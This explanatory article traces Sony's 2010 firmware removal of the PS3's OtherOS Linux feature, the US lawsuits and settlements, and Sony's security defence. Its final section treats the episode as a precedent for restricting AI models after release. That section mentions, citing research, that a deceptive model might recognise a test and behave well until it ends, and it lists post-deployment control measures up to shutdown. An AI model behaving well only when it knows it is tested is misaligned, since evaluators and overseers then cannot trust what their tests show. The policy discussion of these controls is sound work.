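# Sony's removal of OtherOS from the PlayStation 3 as a precedent for restricting AI capabilities after sale

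## What Sony sold, what it removed and what owners could do

OtherOS was a feature of the early PlayStation 3 (PS3), the game console that Sony Computer Entertainment launched in November 2006. It let owners install a second operating system, usually Linux, and use the console as an ordinary computer. On 1 April 2010 Sony released a firmware update, version 3.21, that disabled the feature. Firmware is the built-in software that runs a device, and its maker can usually replace it after sale. Owners could refuse the update, but they then lost access to Sony's online service and to new games. Some owners sued, and Sony eventually settled.

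The episode bears on AI because AI vendors also change products that customers already use. How much a vendor can change depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the vendor's computers, and customers use it through an app or programming interface. Open weights are a model's numerical parameters, published so that anyone can download and run the model. On-device AI runs on the customer's own phone, car or laptop, though the vendor can often alter it through updates. The PS3 is closest to on-device AI, since the owner had the machine at home and Sony could change it through updates. That comparison is an inference, as the 2010 dispute was about consoles and Linux. What can AI vendors learn from the episode if they want to withdraw a capability that customers already use?

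### How OtherOS worked

In the *Overview of the Open Platform for the PLAYSTATION®3 system* on its website, Sony Computer Entertainment told owners that Linux would turn the console into an "entry-level personal computer" with hundreds of applications. It said Linux would also give them a complete development environment for the Cell, the processor Sony had designed with IBM and Toshiba. Sony did not write a version of Linux for the console or provide technical support for running one, but it linked to outside groups that did.

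To install Linux, the owner first reformatted the console's hard disk, which erased the data saved there, and set aside a partition (a separate section of the disk) for Linux. Linux could not use the whole disk, because Sony's own system always occupied a partition. Sony Computer Entertainment's *Installing the boot loader and the Linux operating system* describes the remaining steps. Using a PC, the owner copied a boot loader, a small program that starts an operating system, onto a USB stick or a disc under a specified file name. The owner then chose "Install Other OS" from the console's settings menu, made "Other OS" the default system, restarted the machine and put in a Linux disc. To return to games, the owner typed one command or, if that failed, held the power button until the console beeped twice, according to Sony Computer Entertainment's *FAQ*.

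Linux also had only limited access to the hardware. It ran on top of a hypervisor, a layer of Sony software that passed some of its requests to the machine and rejected others. According to Sony Computer Entertainment's *Linux Kernel Overview* (2008), Linux could read and write the hard disk, use the network, play sound and work with USB devices. It could also read discs in the Blu-ray drive, but the hypervisor refused certain drive commands "because of security issues". The hypervisor gave Linux no direct access to the graphics chip, so Linux drew its screen without hardware acceleration, which was fast enough for a spreadsheet but too slow for a demanding 3D game. Linux had more access to the main processor, the Cell. Linderman (2010), in slides on an Air Force computing cluster, counted six of its eight number-crunching units as available.

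The PlayStation 3 supported Linux from launch. Sony issued the first version of the programmers' overview on 11 November 2006, six days before the console went on sale in North America.

### How Sony and its partners promoted it

Much of the surviving record of the marketing comes from the owners who sued. They had every reason to pick the strongest quotes, though the quotes are from public interviews. Ventura, Huber and colleagues' *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2010) quotes Ken Kutaragi, then head of Sony Computer Entertainment, who said in 2006 that the PS3 was "clearly a computer". It also quotes Phil Harrison, who ran Sony's game studios and in February 2007 called the install option "one of the most powerful things about the PS3".

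Sony also worked with Terra Soft, a small Colorado company that made a version of Linux called Yellow Dog. Terra Soft (2006) announced that Sony had approached it in the autumn of 2005, a year before the launch, to develop and manage a supercomputing cluster (many machines linked to work as one) built on the Cell and Linux. A week later, Terra Soft issued a second release (2006), about Yellow Dog Linux for the PS3. In the installation manual, it told buyers that when Sony designed the console "it was fully intended" that they could play games, watch films and run a full Linux system. GameSpot's *Yellow Dog Linux launches for PS3* repeated this to a much wider audience, and Fixstars' *Guide to Installing YDL for PS3* (2009), dated 29 June, still included the same sentence. Because Sony chose Terra Soft as a partner, the statement is some evidence of Sony's intentions, though weaker than Sony's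 own web page.

The plaintiffs' *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2014) reproduces the wording on the box and in the manual. The manual had an entry for installing "other system software on the hard disk" and referred readers to the Open Platform website. On the box, Sony said only that it reserved part of the disk for system administration, maintenance and "additional options", so a shopper reading it in a store would not have learned about Linux. The plaintiffs also cited the slogan "It only does everything", which they read as covering Linux. The slogan is weak evidence because Sony introduced it with a later model that could not run Linux, according to Shacknews' *Next PS3 Firmware Update Removes Linux Support*.

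Researchers were among those who used OtherOS. In *The PlayStation 3 for high-performance scientific computing*, Kurzak, Buttari and colleagues expected the console to be the cheapest Cell-based system on the market, and noted that Linux could reach the network card through the hypervisor, which made clusters practical. The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, had a cluster of 336 consoles and asked for 2,200 more. In a document quoted in the 2014 complaint, the laboratory gave price as its reason, since two consoles cost around $600 while a server with two Cell processors could cost up to $8,000.

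### The Slim, and a promise to existing owners

On 18 August 2009, Sony announced a thinner, cheaper PlayStation 3, soon known as the Slim, at $299. In its press release, Sony Computer Entertainment's *New Slimmer and Lighter PlayStation®3 to Hit Worldwide Market this September* (2009), Sony listed "Removal of 'Install Other OS' feature" among the console's features. Sony explained that the new console would focus on games and other entertainment content.

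A Sony representative was more candid on a developer forum, writing that every significant hardware change meant more work on the hypervisor's drivers. Sony did not want to pay for that work in a model built to be cheap. The Register's *Sony explains PS3 Slim's loss of Linux option* (2009) reported the exchange and added a second possible motive. Sony sold the PS3 at a loss, so it lost money when a laboratory bought racks of consoles and no games. Neither of Sony's own explanations involved security.

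Dropping OtherOS from the new PS3 Slim took nothing from anyone, because buyers knew, or could have known, what they were getting. Owners of older consoles worried that a future firmware update might remove it from their machines too, and Sony responded within days. On 21 August, Geoff Levand, the Sony engineer who maintained Linux for the console, told a developers' mailing list in *No otheros feature on new PS3 slim ?* (2009) that Sony was "committed to continue the support for previously sold models" and that the feature "will not be disabled in future firmware releases". The same month John Koller, Sony's director of hardware marketing in America, told the news site Ars Technica that owners of earlier models could change the operating system if they wanted to.

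In January 2010 George Hotz, a hacker who had previously unlocked iPhones, published an exploit that got past the PS3's hypervisor. Using it required opening the case and sending a pulse lasting about 40 billionths of a second to one point on the circuit board, according to Edge (2010) in *The demise of PlayStation Linux*.

Sony's assurance did not change at first. On 8 February another member of the mailing list asked about the Slim, and Levand's reply the next day, *ps3 slim* (2010), repeated the August text word for word. Later that month a Linux developer, David Woodhouse, wrote that it was good to have a public assurance from Sony. Levand's reply on 26 February, *No otheros feature on new PS3 slim ?* (2010), was more guarded. Levand wrote that the text "was provided to me by SCE [Sony Computer Entertainment] management", that a maintainer could really only help with technical matters,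 and that questions about the statement should go to PlayStation customer support.

The assurance came from management, so Sony cannot easily dismiss it as an engineer's optimism, and Sony let it stand after the exploit was public. But Levand wrote to a list of programmers, not to shoppers, and most owners had bought their consoles before then, so the assurance can hardly have persuaded them to buy. It does matter for what owners could reasonably expect from then on, including any who bought an older model in the autumn of 2009 because of it. Sony acted against the assurance a month after Levand's last message.

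### Update 3.21 and the forced choice

Sony announced the update on 28 March 2010, four days before its release, in the PlayStation Blog post *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010). It wrote that the update "will disable the 'Install Other OS' feature" because of "security concerns", and that the change would help owners keep their access to games and entertainment "on a more secure system". Sony did not describe a threat, mention Hotz or refer to the assurance it had given in February.

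Sony did not force the software onto consoles sitting in people's homes. People and organisations using OtherOS "can choose not to upgrade", the company wrote, and it then listed what that choice would cost them. Set side by side, the two options looked like this:

| What the console could do | Owner installs Update 3.21 | Owner refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Run Linux through OtherOS | Lost | Kept |
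| Open files on the Linux partition | Lost, unless copied elsewhere first | Kept |
| Sign in to PlayStation Network (PSN), Sony's online service, for online play and chat | Kept | Lost |
| Play games and Blu-ray films that require version 3.21 or later | Kept | Lost |
| Play copy-protected video from a media server | Kept | Lost |
| Receive later features and improvements | Kept | Lost |
| Play older games and discs that do not require the update | Kept | Kept |

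Before 1 April, a single console could run Linux and join online games. Afterwards, Sony offered no version of the software that allowed both.

Owners also faced some smaller losses. In the 2010 complaint, the plaintiffs alleged that people who installed the update lost the disk space they had set aside for Linux, and that Sony's warning about data was inadequate. Sony's blog post did tell users to make a backup first, but an owner who accepted the update without reading the post might well have missed that advice. Those who refused the update could not spend money already in their PSN accounts, and those with a prepaid year of Qore, a $24.99 online magazine about the console, lost the rest of the subscription. A buyer might also not find out that a new game needed the update until after opening the box, when shops would no longer take the game back.

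Owners who refused the update also gave up more over time, since each new game or film could require newer firmware. Edge reported a worry at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that new Blu-ray discs might go further and revoke the decryption key in old firmware, disabling the drive altogether. According to PlayStation's current *PS3™ support* page, owners who want to play Blu-ray discs must install the latest system software to renew the console's Blu-ray encryption key.

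Within days, readers commenting on Edge's article were arguing about whether Sony had taken anything from owners who refused the update. One said that a console without the update could still do everything it had done before, and that Sony had changed its network, which no longer accepted the console. Another replied that the earlier set of functions was gone whichever option an owner chose. The second reader seems right about PSN, which owners had been using on the same machine as Linux and which Sony had advertised alongside Linux. The first has a fair point about future games and films. No owner had these yet on 31 March, so it is harder to say that Sony took them away.

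The update affected owners differently. Those who only played games lost an option they had never used. A laboratory running a Linux cluster didn't need PSN and could decline the update. Owners who used the console for both had no good option. Of the five plaintiffs named in 2010, Anthony Ventura and Jason Baker refused the update and went without online play. Jonathan Huber and Antal Herz installed it and lost their Linux systems. Elton Stovell also installed it. He had never used OtherOS but had bought the console intending to.

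Owners who refused the update, including laboratories, could still lose OtherOS if a fault such as a broken disc drive sent their console to Sony for repair. Sony installed the latest system software during repairs and stated on its support site, in a passage quoted in the plaintiffs' complaint, "Users will not be able to use Linux after the repair." The Slim could not replace these consoles because it had never run Linux. The Air Force laboratory told Ars Technica that it would keep using the consoles it had, but that Sony's decision would make it "difficult to replace systems that break or fail".

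In the first weeks, owners had few options besides installing or refusing the update. Hotz promised modified firmware that would keep Linux running, but using it meant trusting a hacker's software over Sony's. A few owners turned to the retailer instead. Commenters under Sony's announcement shared the case of a European owner who had complained to Amazon, citing a European directive requiring goods to match the seller's description. Amazon refunded £84, about a fifth of the console's price, and let the owner keep the console.

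## What the American courts decided and what owners were paid

Anthony Ventura filed the first American owner's lawsuit on 27 April 2010, within a month of the update, in the federal court for northern California. Six more groups of owners had sued over the same facts by mid-June, according to the case history attached to the district court's final order, *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2018). Judge Richard Seeborg combined the seven suits into one case. Every ruling in it has the same name, so the judge and date are the easiest way to tell them apart.

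The owners wanted money and an order making Sony restore OtherOS. In their joint complaint of July 2010, they relied mainly on warranty and deception claims. In a warranty claim, a buyer argues that the seller broke a promise about the product, either one the seller made or one the law implies. In a deception claim, the buyer argues that the advertising was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, regardless of the contract's terms. Six of the seven original suits had also alleged breach of contract, but the owners dropped that claim from the joint complaint. The warranty claims failed at every stage. The deception claims failed at first but were revived on appeal, and Sony then settled them.

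### Seeborg's two orders

Sony asked Seeborg to dismiss the case before trial. To rule on such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If they would, the case can continue, but the plaintiffs must still prove it.

On 17 February 2011 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *In re Sony PS3 Other OS Litigation* (2011), dismissed every claim except one, but allowed the owners to rewrite their complaint. Nobody disputed that the consoles could run Linux when people bought them. Judge Seeborg's main objection was that the owners had found statements about Linux in Sony's manual and on its website, but none about how long the feature would last. He would not treat a description of a feature as a promise to keep it. The implied warranty claims also failed because, under California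 law, those warranties bind only the party that sold the goods, and the owners had bought their consoles from shops.

Seeborg was more sympathetic to owners in his footnotes. Sony had argued that an owner whose console died completely in its second year would have no claim under the one-year written warranty, so an owner who lost a single feature should not do better. Seeborg accepted this for a part that breaks down. But when a maker deliberately disables a feature on machines that still work, he wrote, "it would not be irrational to apply a different rule", though he left open whether that rule belonged to warranty law. In another footnote he suggested that Sony's statements about OtherOS might have misled buyers, even without any promise, if Sony believed all along that it could disable the feature whenever it liked.

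Only one claim survived in February, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. One provision forbids sending code that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Sony argued that its licence allowed the update and that owners had installed it themselves, knowing what it would do. Seeborg found that Sony had not yet conclusively shown either point.

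The owners filed a new complaint in March with more about how long the console should last, quoting Sony's statements that the PS3 would have a "ten year life cycle". On 8 December 2011, in a second order, *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2011), Seeborg dismissed every claim, including the anti-hacking claim, and refused to let the owners try again.

The owners had compared Sony to a carmaker, Toyota, disabling the batteries in its hybrids so that they ran only on petrol. Seeborg thought this left out PSN, and he offered a "somewhat fanciful" comparison in which Toyota advertised that hybrid owners could use a driving park with no speed limit, but later admitted only hybrids with the battery disabled. A driver who kept the battery working would lose access to the park but still own a complete hybrid. Likewise, an owner who refused Update 3.21 still had a console that played games and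 ran Linux.

He then reasoned that PSN was a service Sony ran, separate from the console, and that the owners had alleged nothing that obliged Sony to run it for any particular period. If Sony could close PSN, it could also limit PSN to people who agreed to give up OtherOS. Owners who installed the update had therefore agreed to lose OtherOS, and owners who refused it had lost only access to PSN, which they had no right to keep. The choice may have been difficult for people who valued both features, he wrote, "but it was still a choice".

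The argument is weakest where it moves from closing PSN to setting conditions on it. A buyer who accepts that an online service may end one day has not obviously agreed to let the seller use the service to take back part of the machine. The driving park analogy also leaves out the new games and Blu-ray discs that owners could not play at home without the update. To include that loss, Toyota's hybrids would also have to reject some new kinds of fuel. Seeborg mentioned those losses in his summary of the facts, but his reasoning is almost entirely about PSN.

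He also took the Air Force laboratory's plan to keep using its consoles as evidence that Sony had forced nobody to give up Linux. That conclusion seems right for laboratories, but the plan is weak evidence about people who used one console for both Linux and PSN.

The anti-hacking claim failed for a related reason. Sony had removed OtherOS only from consoles whose owners chose to install the update, and the owners did not allege that Sony had hidden what the update would do. Sony's plain warning on the PlayStation Blog helped its defense against this claim.

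Seeborg's reasoning might help an AI company even more than it helped Sony. A PS3 owner who gave up PSN still had a working machine, but a hosted model is entirely a service of the kind Seeborg thought Sony could restrict. This is an inference from a ruling about consoles, and the appeal judges did not accept the same reasoning for the deception claims.

Seeborg ended by calling the owners' frustration "genuine and understandable". He thought Sony's decision "may have been questionable" as a way to build customer loyalty, but he found no legal wrong in it.

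### The appeal

The owners took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. On 6 January 2014 three judges upheld the dismissal of nine of the fifteen claims and revived the other six. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2014) takes the claims one at a time, with these results:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Express warranty | Failed | Sony made no clear promise of both Linux and PSN for ten years |
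| Implied warranties (two claims) | Failed | The combination was not an ordinary use of a console, and Sony had no reason to know of a buyer's special purpose |
| Federal warranty statute | Failed | It depends on the state warranty claims |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Failed | Owners installed the update voluntarily |
| Unjust enrichment | Failed | Owners had other adequate legal remedies |
| Conversion, meaning wrongful control of property | Failed | The owners' opening brief did not discuss it |
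| Unconscionable contract terms | Failed | The owners argued it only in a footnote |
| Advertising with intent to defraud | Failed | The owners alleged that Sony could remove the feature, not that it planned to |
| Misdescribing a product's characteristics or quality (two claims) | Revived | Buyers relied on Sony's statements and paid extra |
| False advertising | Revived | The public was likely to be deceived |
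| Unfair competition: fraudulent, unlawful and unfair practices (three claims) | Revived | Deceptive advertising, and an injury that owners could not reasonably avoid |

To win on express warranty, the owners had to show that Sony had promised they could run Linux and use PSN on the same machine, and that the promise still applied when they lost that ability in April 2010. Sony had talked about a ten-year life for the PS3, but not for that combination. The judges added that even if Sony had promised that the console would work as a computer, its written hardware warranty validly limited the promise to one year from purchase, which had run out before April 2010.

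The one-year limit would not have barred a claim by someone who bought an older model in autumn 2009, after Sony had assured owners that OtherOS would stay. That buyer would still have needed a promise covering both features. Seeborg mentioned the 2009 assurance in his account of the facts, but neither he nor the appeal judges considered whether it could itself be a warranty.

The implied warranty of merchantability covers a product's ordinary uses. The owners had said that Sony used the combination of Linux and PSN to set the PS3 apart from the Wii and the Xbox. The judges took this as a sign that the combination was not an ordinary use of a game console, which weakened the owners' claim. This warranty may therefore protect a distinctive feature less than one that every rival has.

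Owners who could no longer use the money in their PSN accounts also lost, because the complaint did not state the terms on which they had paid it. Seeborg had noted that anyone entitled to a refund could still bring a separate claim.

### The clause about lost functionality

Sony told owners in both its software licence and its terms of service that updates and services "may cause some loss of functionality". According to the owners' lawyers, Rivas, Fisher and Pizzirusso, in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2016), Sony maintained throughout the case that its terms gave it the right to remove OtherOS.

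The Ninth Circuit judges cited the clause twice. In the warranty ruling, they gave it as a further reason not to read Sony's scattered advertising as a promise of both features for ten years. They cited it again in a footnote on unconscionability, the doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce grossly one-sided terms. The owners had barely argued that claim, but the judges said it would have failed anyway because the owners could not point to an agreement that promised both features, and the agreements they did have warned that functions could be lost.

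The judges did not hold in either place that the clause allowed Sony to remove OtherOS. They used it only to show what Sony had not promised. A warning that an update may cause some loss of functions could describe a side effect, such as an old accessory that stops working. It does not plainly cover an update designed to switch off an advertised feature. In February 2011 Seeborg said that Sony had not conclusively shown that its licence covered such an update, and in December he decided the case without relying on any licence term.

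The judges did not mention the clause when they discussed deception and unfairness, so at this early stage it gave Sony no defence to those claims. Sony could have raised it again at trial to argue that sensible buyers would have expected features to change.

### Deception and the lost premium

The revived claims were based on three California statutes: the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, the False Advertising Law and the Unfair Competition Law. For the advertising claims, the owners had to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that there was a contractual promise or a plan to deceive anyone. Under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, they also had to allege that they had relied on a misrepresentation and suffered a loss as a result. They said they had looked at Sony's website, online articles and the label on the box before buying.

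It is hard to see what Sony misrepresented, because OtherOS did work when Sony advertised it. The judges wrote that Sony's statements at the time of sale "mischaracterized the dual functionality" of the PS3 because Sony later made owners choose between the two features. Taken alone, this reasoning is odd, since a later act cannot make an earlier statement false. Seeborg's footnote of February 2011 suggests a better argument, which is that Sony advertised the features while believing it could withdraw them, and the advertising gave buyers no hint of this. The advertising would then have misled buyers about how far they could rely on the features they were paying for.

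The owners said this had cost them money because they had paid more for the PS3 than they would have without the combination. The judges called the extra amount a lost "premium". Suppose a buyer paid $500 for a PS3 but would have paid only $460 knowing that Sony might later take away Linux or PSN. The buyer lost $40 at the time of purchase, so an owner who installed the April 2010 update has the same claim as one who refused it. So does someone like Elton Stovell, who bought the console meaning to use Linux and never did. The theory is much weaker for a buyer who had never heard of OtherOS, because that person did not rely on anything Sony said about it.

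No court calculated the premium. At trial, the owners would have needed evidence of what people would have paid for a PS3 without the combination. Sony maintained that OtherOS did not matter to the vast majority of buyers. If so, the premium would have been close to zero for most of them.

### The forced choice as an unfair practice

The Unfair Competition Law also forbids unfair business practices, even if nobody was deceived. California's courts use three tests of unfairness in consumer cases, and the state's supreme court has not settled on one. The Ninth Circuit applied a test under which a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, they could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

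For the first part, the owners again relied on the premium they had paid for two features, since they had then lost the use of one or the other. On the third part, the judges accepted that the owners had sufficiently alleged an injury they could not reasonably have avoided, because refusing the update meant losing PSN. Seeborg had concluded that the same choice amounted to consent.

The appeal judges did agree with him that owners who had "voluntarily installed" the update could not complain of unauthorised access under the anti-hacking law. The two results are consistent because the laws apply different tests. Someone who agrees to an update has authorised the vendor's access, but may still have had no good alternative. If a vendor withdraws a feature through an update, the customer's click on "install" may therefore defeat a hacking claim without defeating an unfairness claim.

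The second part of the test concerns the benefits. The owners alleged that none were large enough to outweigh the harm, and at this stage the judges had to assume that this was true. The appeal judges did not discuss security, but at a trial Sony could have raised it here by trying to show that the update protected its system or the games people sold on it. The owners could have answered with their allegation, which Seeborg recorded, that Sony really wanted to save money.

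The ruling is weak as a precedent. The judges marked it as unpublished and not precedent, so later courts may consider the reasoning but need not follow it. They decided only that six claims could go ahead. Seeborg's December 2011 order in *In re Sony PS3 Other OS Litigation*, which they partly reversed, is in the published law reports, but a district judge's order does not bind other courts either.

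Back in the district court, the owners filed a third version of the complaint in May 2014, keeping only the California consumer claims. Both sides then spent about ten months gathering evidence. Sony handed over some 26,000 pages of documents, and each side questioned the other's witnesses under oath. No judge or jury ever weighed this evidence, including any evidence about security. The judge who later handled the settlement observed that the case "never progressed beyond a motion to dismiss" and the appeal that followed.

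### The first settlement and its rejection

The two sides agreed to settle in 2016, after a day with a mediator and many months of negotiation. Rivas, Fisher and Pizzirusso asked the court to approve the deal that June. They estimated that Americans had bought about 10 million of the older consoles, at roughly $400 to $600 each. Sony would pay $55 to each owner who could prove they had used Linux on the console, and $9 to each owner who swore that they had bought it with OtherOS in mind or had lost something through the update. Sony set no limit on the number of claims and agreed to pay the owners' lawyers up to $2.25 million.

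Few owners filed claims. The settlement administrator delivered notices to almost 7 million email addresses and received 11,316 claims on time, 2,346 for the larger sum and 8,970 for the smaller. That is about one claim for every 880 consoles. In a later motion, the owners' lawyers calculated that if every claim had succeeded, Sony would have paid about $128,975 for the larger claims and $80,730 for the smaller ones (Fisher, Pizzirusso and Fauth, *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*, 2017). The total is around $210,000, or two cents for each console sold. The lawyers' fee could have been more than ten times that total.

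Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had taken over the case in 2015, refused to approve the deal on 31 January 2017. Her main objection in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2017) was the low number of claims, which she blamed partly on the paperwork. People had to find a receipt or a serial number for a machine they had bought six to ten years earlier, and some had thrown the machine away. Partway through, the two sides let these people get a temporary number, which Sony checked against its PSN records. Gonzalez Rogers asked why anyone had needed a receipt if Sony could look up the purchase.

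Proving the use of Linux was harder still. Owners could submit a picture of Linux running on the console, but those who had installed Update 3.21 could no longer start Linux to take one. They could also submit proof of a purchase or download, or an old message about OtherOS, which most people would not have kept for six years. The administrator rejected 589 of the 2,346 claims in this group, about a quarter. Many of the rejected claimants had sent a signed statement that they had used Linux, and others had sent documents about Yellow Dog Linux, a free download that came with no receipt.

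Sony and the owners' lawyers gave another explanation for the low number, that few buyers had ever cared about OtherOS. They told the judge that about 40,000 people had not downloaded the update, that Sony had received 620 inquiries or complaints about it, and that a mailing list for Linux users had "thousands at most". She would not rely on these figures because nobody had given her evidence for them. Even if they are accurate, they would not show how many people had used OtherOS, because someone who gave up Linux to keep PSN and did not write to Sony would appear in none of the three.

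### The $3.75 million fund

After a third mediation, the two sides reached a new agreement in August 2017. Sony would pay $3.75 million into a fund, and everyone with a valid claim would get an equal share of what remained after costs, up to $65. Claimants no longer needed to prove they had used Linux. They signed a form stating that they had used or known about OtherOS, or believed they had lost something because of the update, and gave a serial number or PSN account name. People who had claimed under the first deal did not have to claim again, even if the administrator had rejected them.

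Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave the settlement preliminary approval in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (November 2017) and final approval on 8 June 2018. She awarded $1.25 million from the settlement fund to the lawyers for fees and costs, and $3,500 to each of the five named owners. The lawyers expected notices and administration to cost another $300,000 to $400,000, which would leave about $2.1 million for claimants.

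| | First settlement (2016) | Second settlement (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to each claimant | $55 with proof of Linux use, otherwise $9 | An equal share, up to $65 |
| Total for claimants | About $210,000 on the claims received | About $2.1 million |
| Lawyers' fees and costs | Up to $2.25 million, on top | $1.25 million, out of the fund |
| Claimants' money per eligible console | About 2 cents | About 21 cents |

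About half of the claimants' gain came from a $1 million cut in the lawyers' fee, and the rest came from Sony. The lawyers Fisher, Pizzirusso and Fauth valued their time and expenses at well over $5 million and recovered less than a quarter of that. This might make a law firm hesitate to bring a similar suit against another vendor.

Under the district court's final order, Sony admitted nothing. The settlement gave owners money but did not restore OtherOS. In return, class members gave up all their claims over the update, expressly including whether Sony's licence and PSN terms allowed it to "alter, remove or modify" the console's features. Sony had relied on those terms since 2010, but the case closed without a ruling on whether they were enough to justify the removal.

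The settlement covered only people who had bought an older PS3 in the United States, from an authorised retailer, for personal or household use. It paid nothing to laboratories such as the Air Force's, or to anyone who had bought a console second-hand. Both groups kept any claims they had, though by 2018 they would have been very late to bring them.

An appeal delayed payment until it was dismissed in September 2018, and the cheques arrived that November. Several claimants who commented on Tassin's (2017) report on the website Top Class Actions said they had received $10.07. Another commenter there cited a forecast of about $10 from a court filing of 5 October. The exact figure comes from these comments, not from the final accounting that Gonzalez Rogers ordered, but people in different states reported the same amount, and it fits the forecast.

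If about $2.1 million was paid out at $10.07 per person, roughly 207,000 to 217,000 people claimed, depending on the cost of the notices. That is about 2% of the number of consoles sold, and more than eighteen times the number of people who claimed under the first deal. Many of them may not have used Linux on a PS3, because the new form also accepted people who had only known about the feature. Everyone would have received the full $65 only if there had been fewer than about 33,000 claims.

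Some claimants later reported a second cheque, for $3.02. The settlement agreement had set aside money from uncashed cheques for two consumer-law charities, but Top Class Actions told one commenter that the second payment came from that money, so the plan had apparently changed. If so, roughly 23% of claimants never cashed the first cheque, since their $10.07 each would have covered $3.02 for each of the others (0.23 × $10.07 ≈ 0.77 × $3.02).

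An owner who cashed both cheques received $13.09, about 2% to 3% of the console's price. Sony paid 37.5 cents for each console it had sold, plus its own legal costs over eight years.

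## The view that vendors may, and sometimes must, restrict a product after sale

No judge ruled on whether Sony had a good reason to remove OtherOS, but Sony defended the decision at length in court and later before the US Copyright Office. Its lawyers argued that a console buyer owns the machine but only licenses its software, and that the maker must be free to change that software when somebody finds a way to attack it. AI safety researchers make a similar argument about AI models, where the possible harm is much greater than copied games.

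### Sony's defence

Sony's American subsidiary first asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss the owners' case in September 2010. Its lawyers said the contracts gave buyers "a license, not an ownership interest" in the software (Orland, 2010, *Sony Asks For Dismissal Of PS3 'Other OS' Class Action*; The Escapist, *Self-serving Small Print*). Wilson, a critic who wrote to the Copyright Office, quotes Sony's side as calling use of the software "a privilege that Sony conveys".

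Sony still relies on the difference between a licence and ownership. In June 2026 four customers sued it in the same federal court, saying it had not properly told them that paying for a downloadable game does not give them permanent access. Fortune (2026) reported that Sony asked the court to dismiss that case too.

After the owners rewrote their OtherOS complaint in March 2011, Sony Computer Entertainment America gave its fullest statement of the argument in its *Defendant's Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss*. "The law does not require software to be accessible and functional forever," its lawyers wrote. They said nearly every software licence includes a warning that the vendor may have to change the product for security or copyright reasons. They also cited an earlier ruling about an online game, in which a federal judge reasoned that if such clauses were invalid, every game company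 would have to keep its games running forever or face lawsuits over lost data.

This argument is strong for services, because a company that could never shut down a server would hesitate to launch one. It is weaker for a feature that runs on the customer's own machine and costs the vendor nothing from day to day, although Sony did have to keep OtherOS working with each new firmware version.

The owners had called the terms hidden and one-sided. Sony replied that the licence was less than two and a half printed pages long, with the clause about lost functions in the same type size as the rest. The PSN terms also warned that an update might change the console's "current operating system". Sony argued that owners had agreed in advance to updates like 3.21 by accepting both documents. The appeal judges later cited the clause only as evidence of what Sony had not promised.

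Sony argued that owners had then agreed a second time by installing an update that, in The Register's (2011) summary, they "were free to accept or reject". The owners called this a Hobson's choice, a choice with only one real option. Sony's lawyers answered in a footnote that a Hobson's choice still counts as a choice under the anti-hacking law.

Sony also had to deal with its 2009 assurance, made on a mailing list, that OtherOS would stay. Its American subsidiary, SCEA, described this as a promise "by another entity, not SCEA", and pointed out that the plaintiffs had bought their consoles years before. The second point is a good one, but the first is unlikely to impress customers, who see one company called Sony and have no reason to know which subsidiary made the promise.

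Sony Computer Entertainment America's *Defendant's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2011) argues that it would be unfair for a customer to accept limited software at a certain price, enjoy it for years, and then renegotiate when the vendor uses one of the limits. It adds that Sony had promised a working console for one year and had delivered it.

### Why one owner's console could matter to others

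The court briefs mention hacking but give little detail about how it worked. Sony Computer Entertainment America (2012) explained this in February of that year, when it opposed the Electronic Frontier Foundation's request that the Copyright Office let owners bypass the locks on their consoles. It described the PS3's security as a chain of checks. When the console starts, a small program checks that nobody has tampered with the next part of the firmware before loading it. That part checks the one after it, and so on. Once the firmware is running, it refuses to run any game without a digital signature, a code that only Sony can produce.

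An attacker who breaks one link in a chain of security checks can skip all the later ones. According to Sony, hackers did this by exploiting weaknesses in Linux running under OtherOS, which Sony "could not control or patch". Linux came from outside groups and owners could install any version, so Sony could not fix the weaknesses by changing its own code. It concluded that it had to make owners choose between OtherOS and PSN.

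The harm would then spread beyond the owner who had modified a console. People could copy games and share them online, and publishers who expected to lose sales might make fewer games for the PS3 or spend less on them. Players could also alter online games in ways that spoiled them for people with unmodified consoles. This is the best argument for forcing owners to choose between OtherOS and PSN, because an insecure console kept offline is mostly a risk to its owner, while one connected to PSN can affect everyone else there. Sony therefore had a better reason to keep those consoles off its network than to disable Linux on all of them.

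Sony considered the loss to owners very small, estimating that fewer than 2,000 had ever used OtherOS. That estimate was probably too low, since about 1,750 claims from Linux users in the United States alone passed verification in the first settlement, and most eligible owners never filed one. But even a number many times higher would be a tiny share of the 60 million consoles Sony had sold by 2012.

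### The same argument for AI models

An AI developer can test a model before release and still miss something dangerous. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave the main reasons in *Deployment corrections*. Tests cannot cover everything that millions of people will try, and some problems arise only when a model interacts with other software. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Even if the tests miss nothing, a model can become more capable after release because users discover better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

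That last reason has become more important since 2023. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers and users now get more from a finished model without retraining it, by letting it reason for longer, running it many times on the same problem, or building it into an agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with other software. A safety test on release day may therefore be a poor guide to what people can do with the same model a year later.

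O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed that developers prepare in advance to restrict models already in use. They called these measures deployment corrections and sorted them into five groups:

| Type of correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for approved customers |
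| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, shorten the text a model can handle at once, or stop customers from training it further |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from the web and other tools |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market, switch off its computers or delete it |

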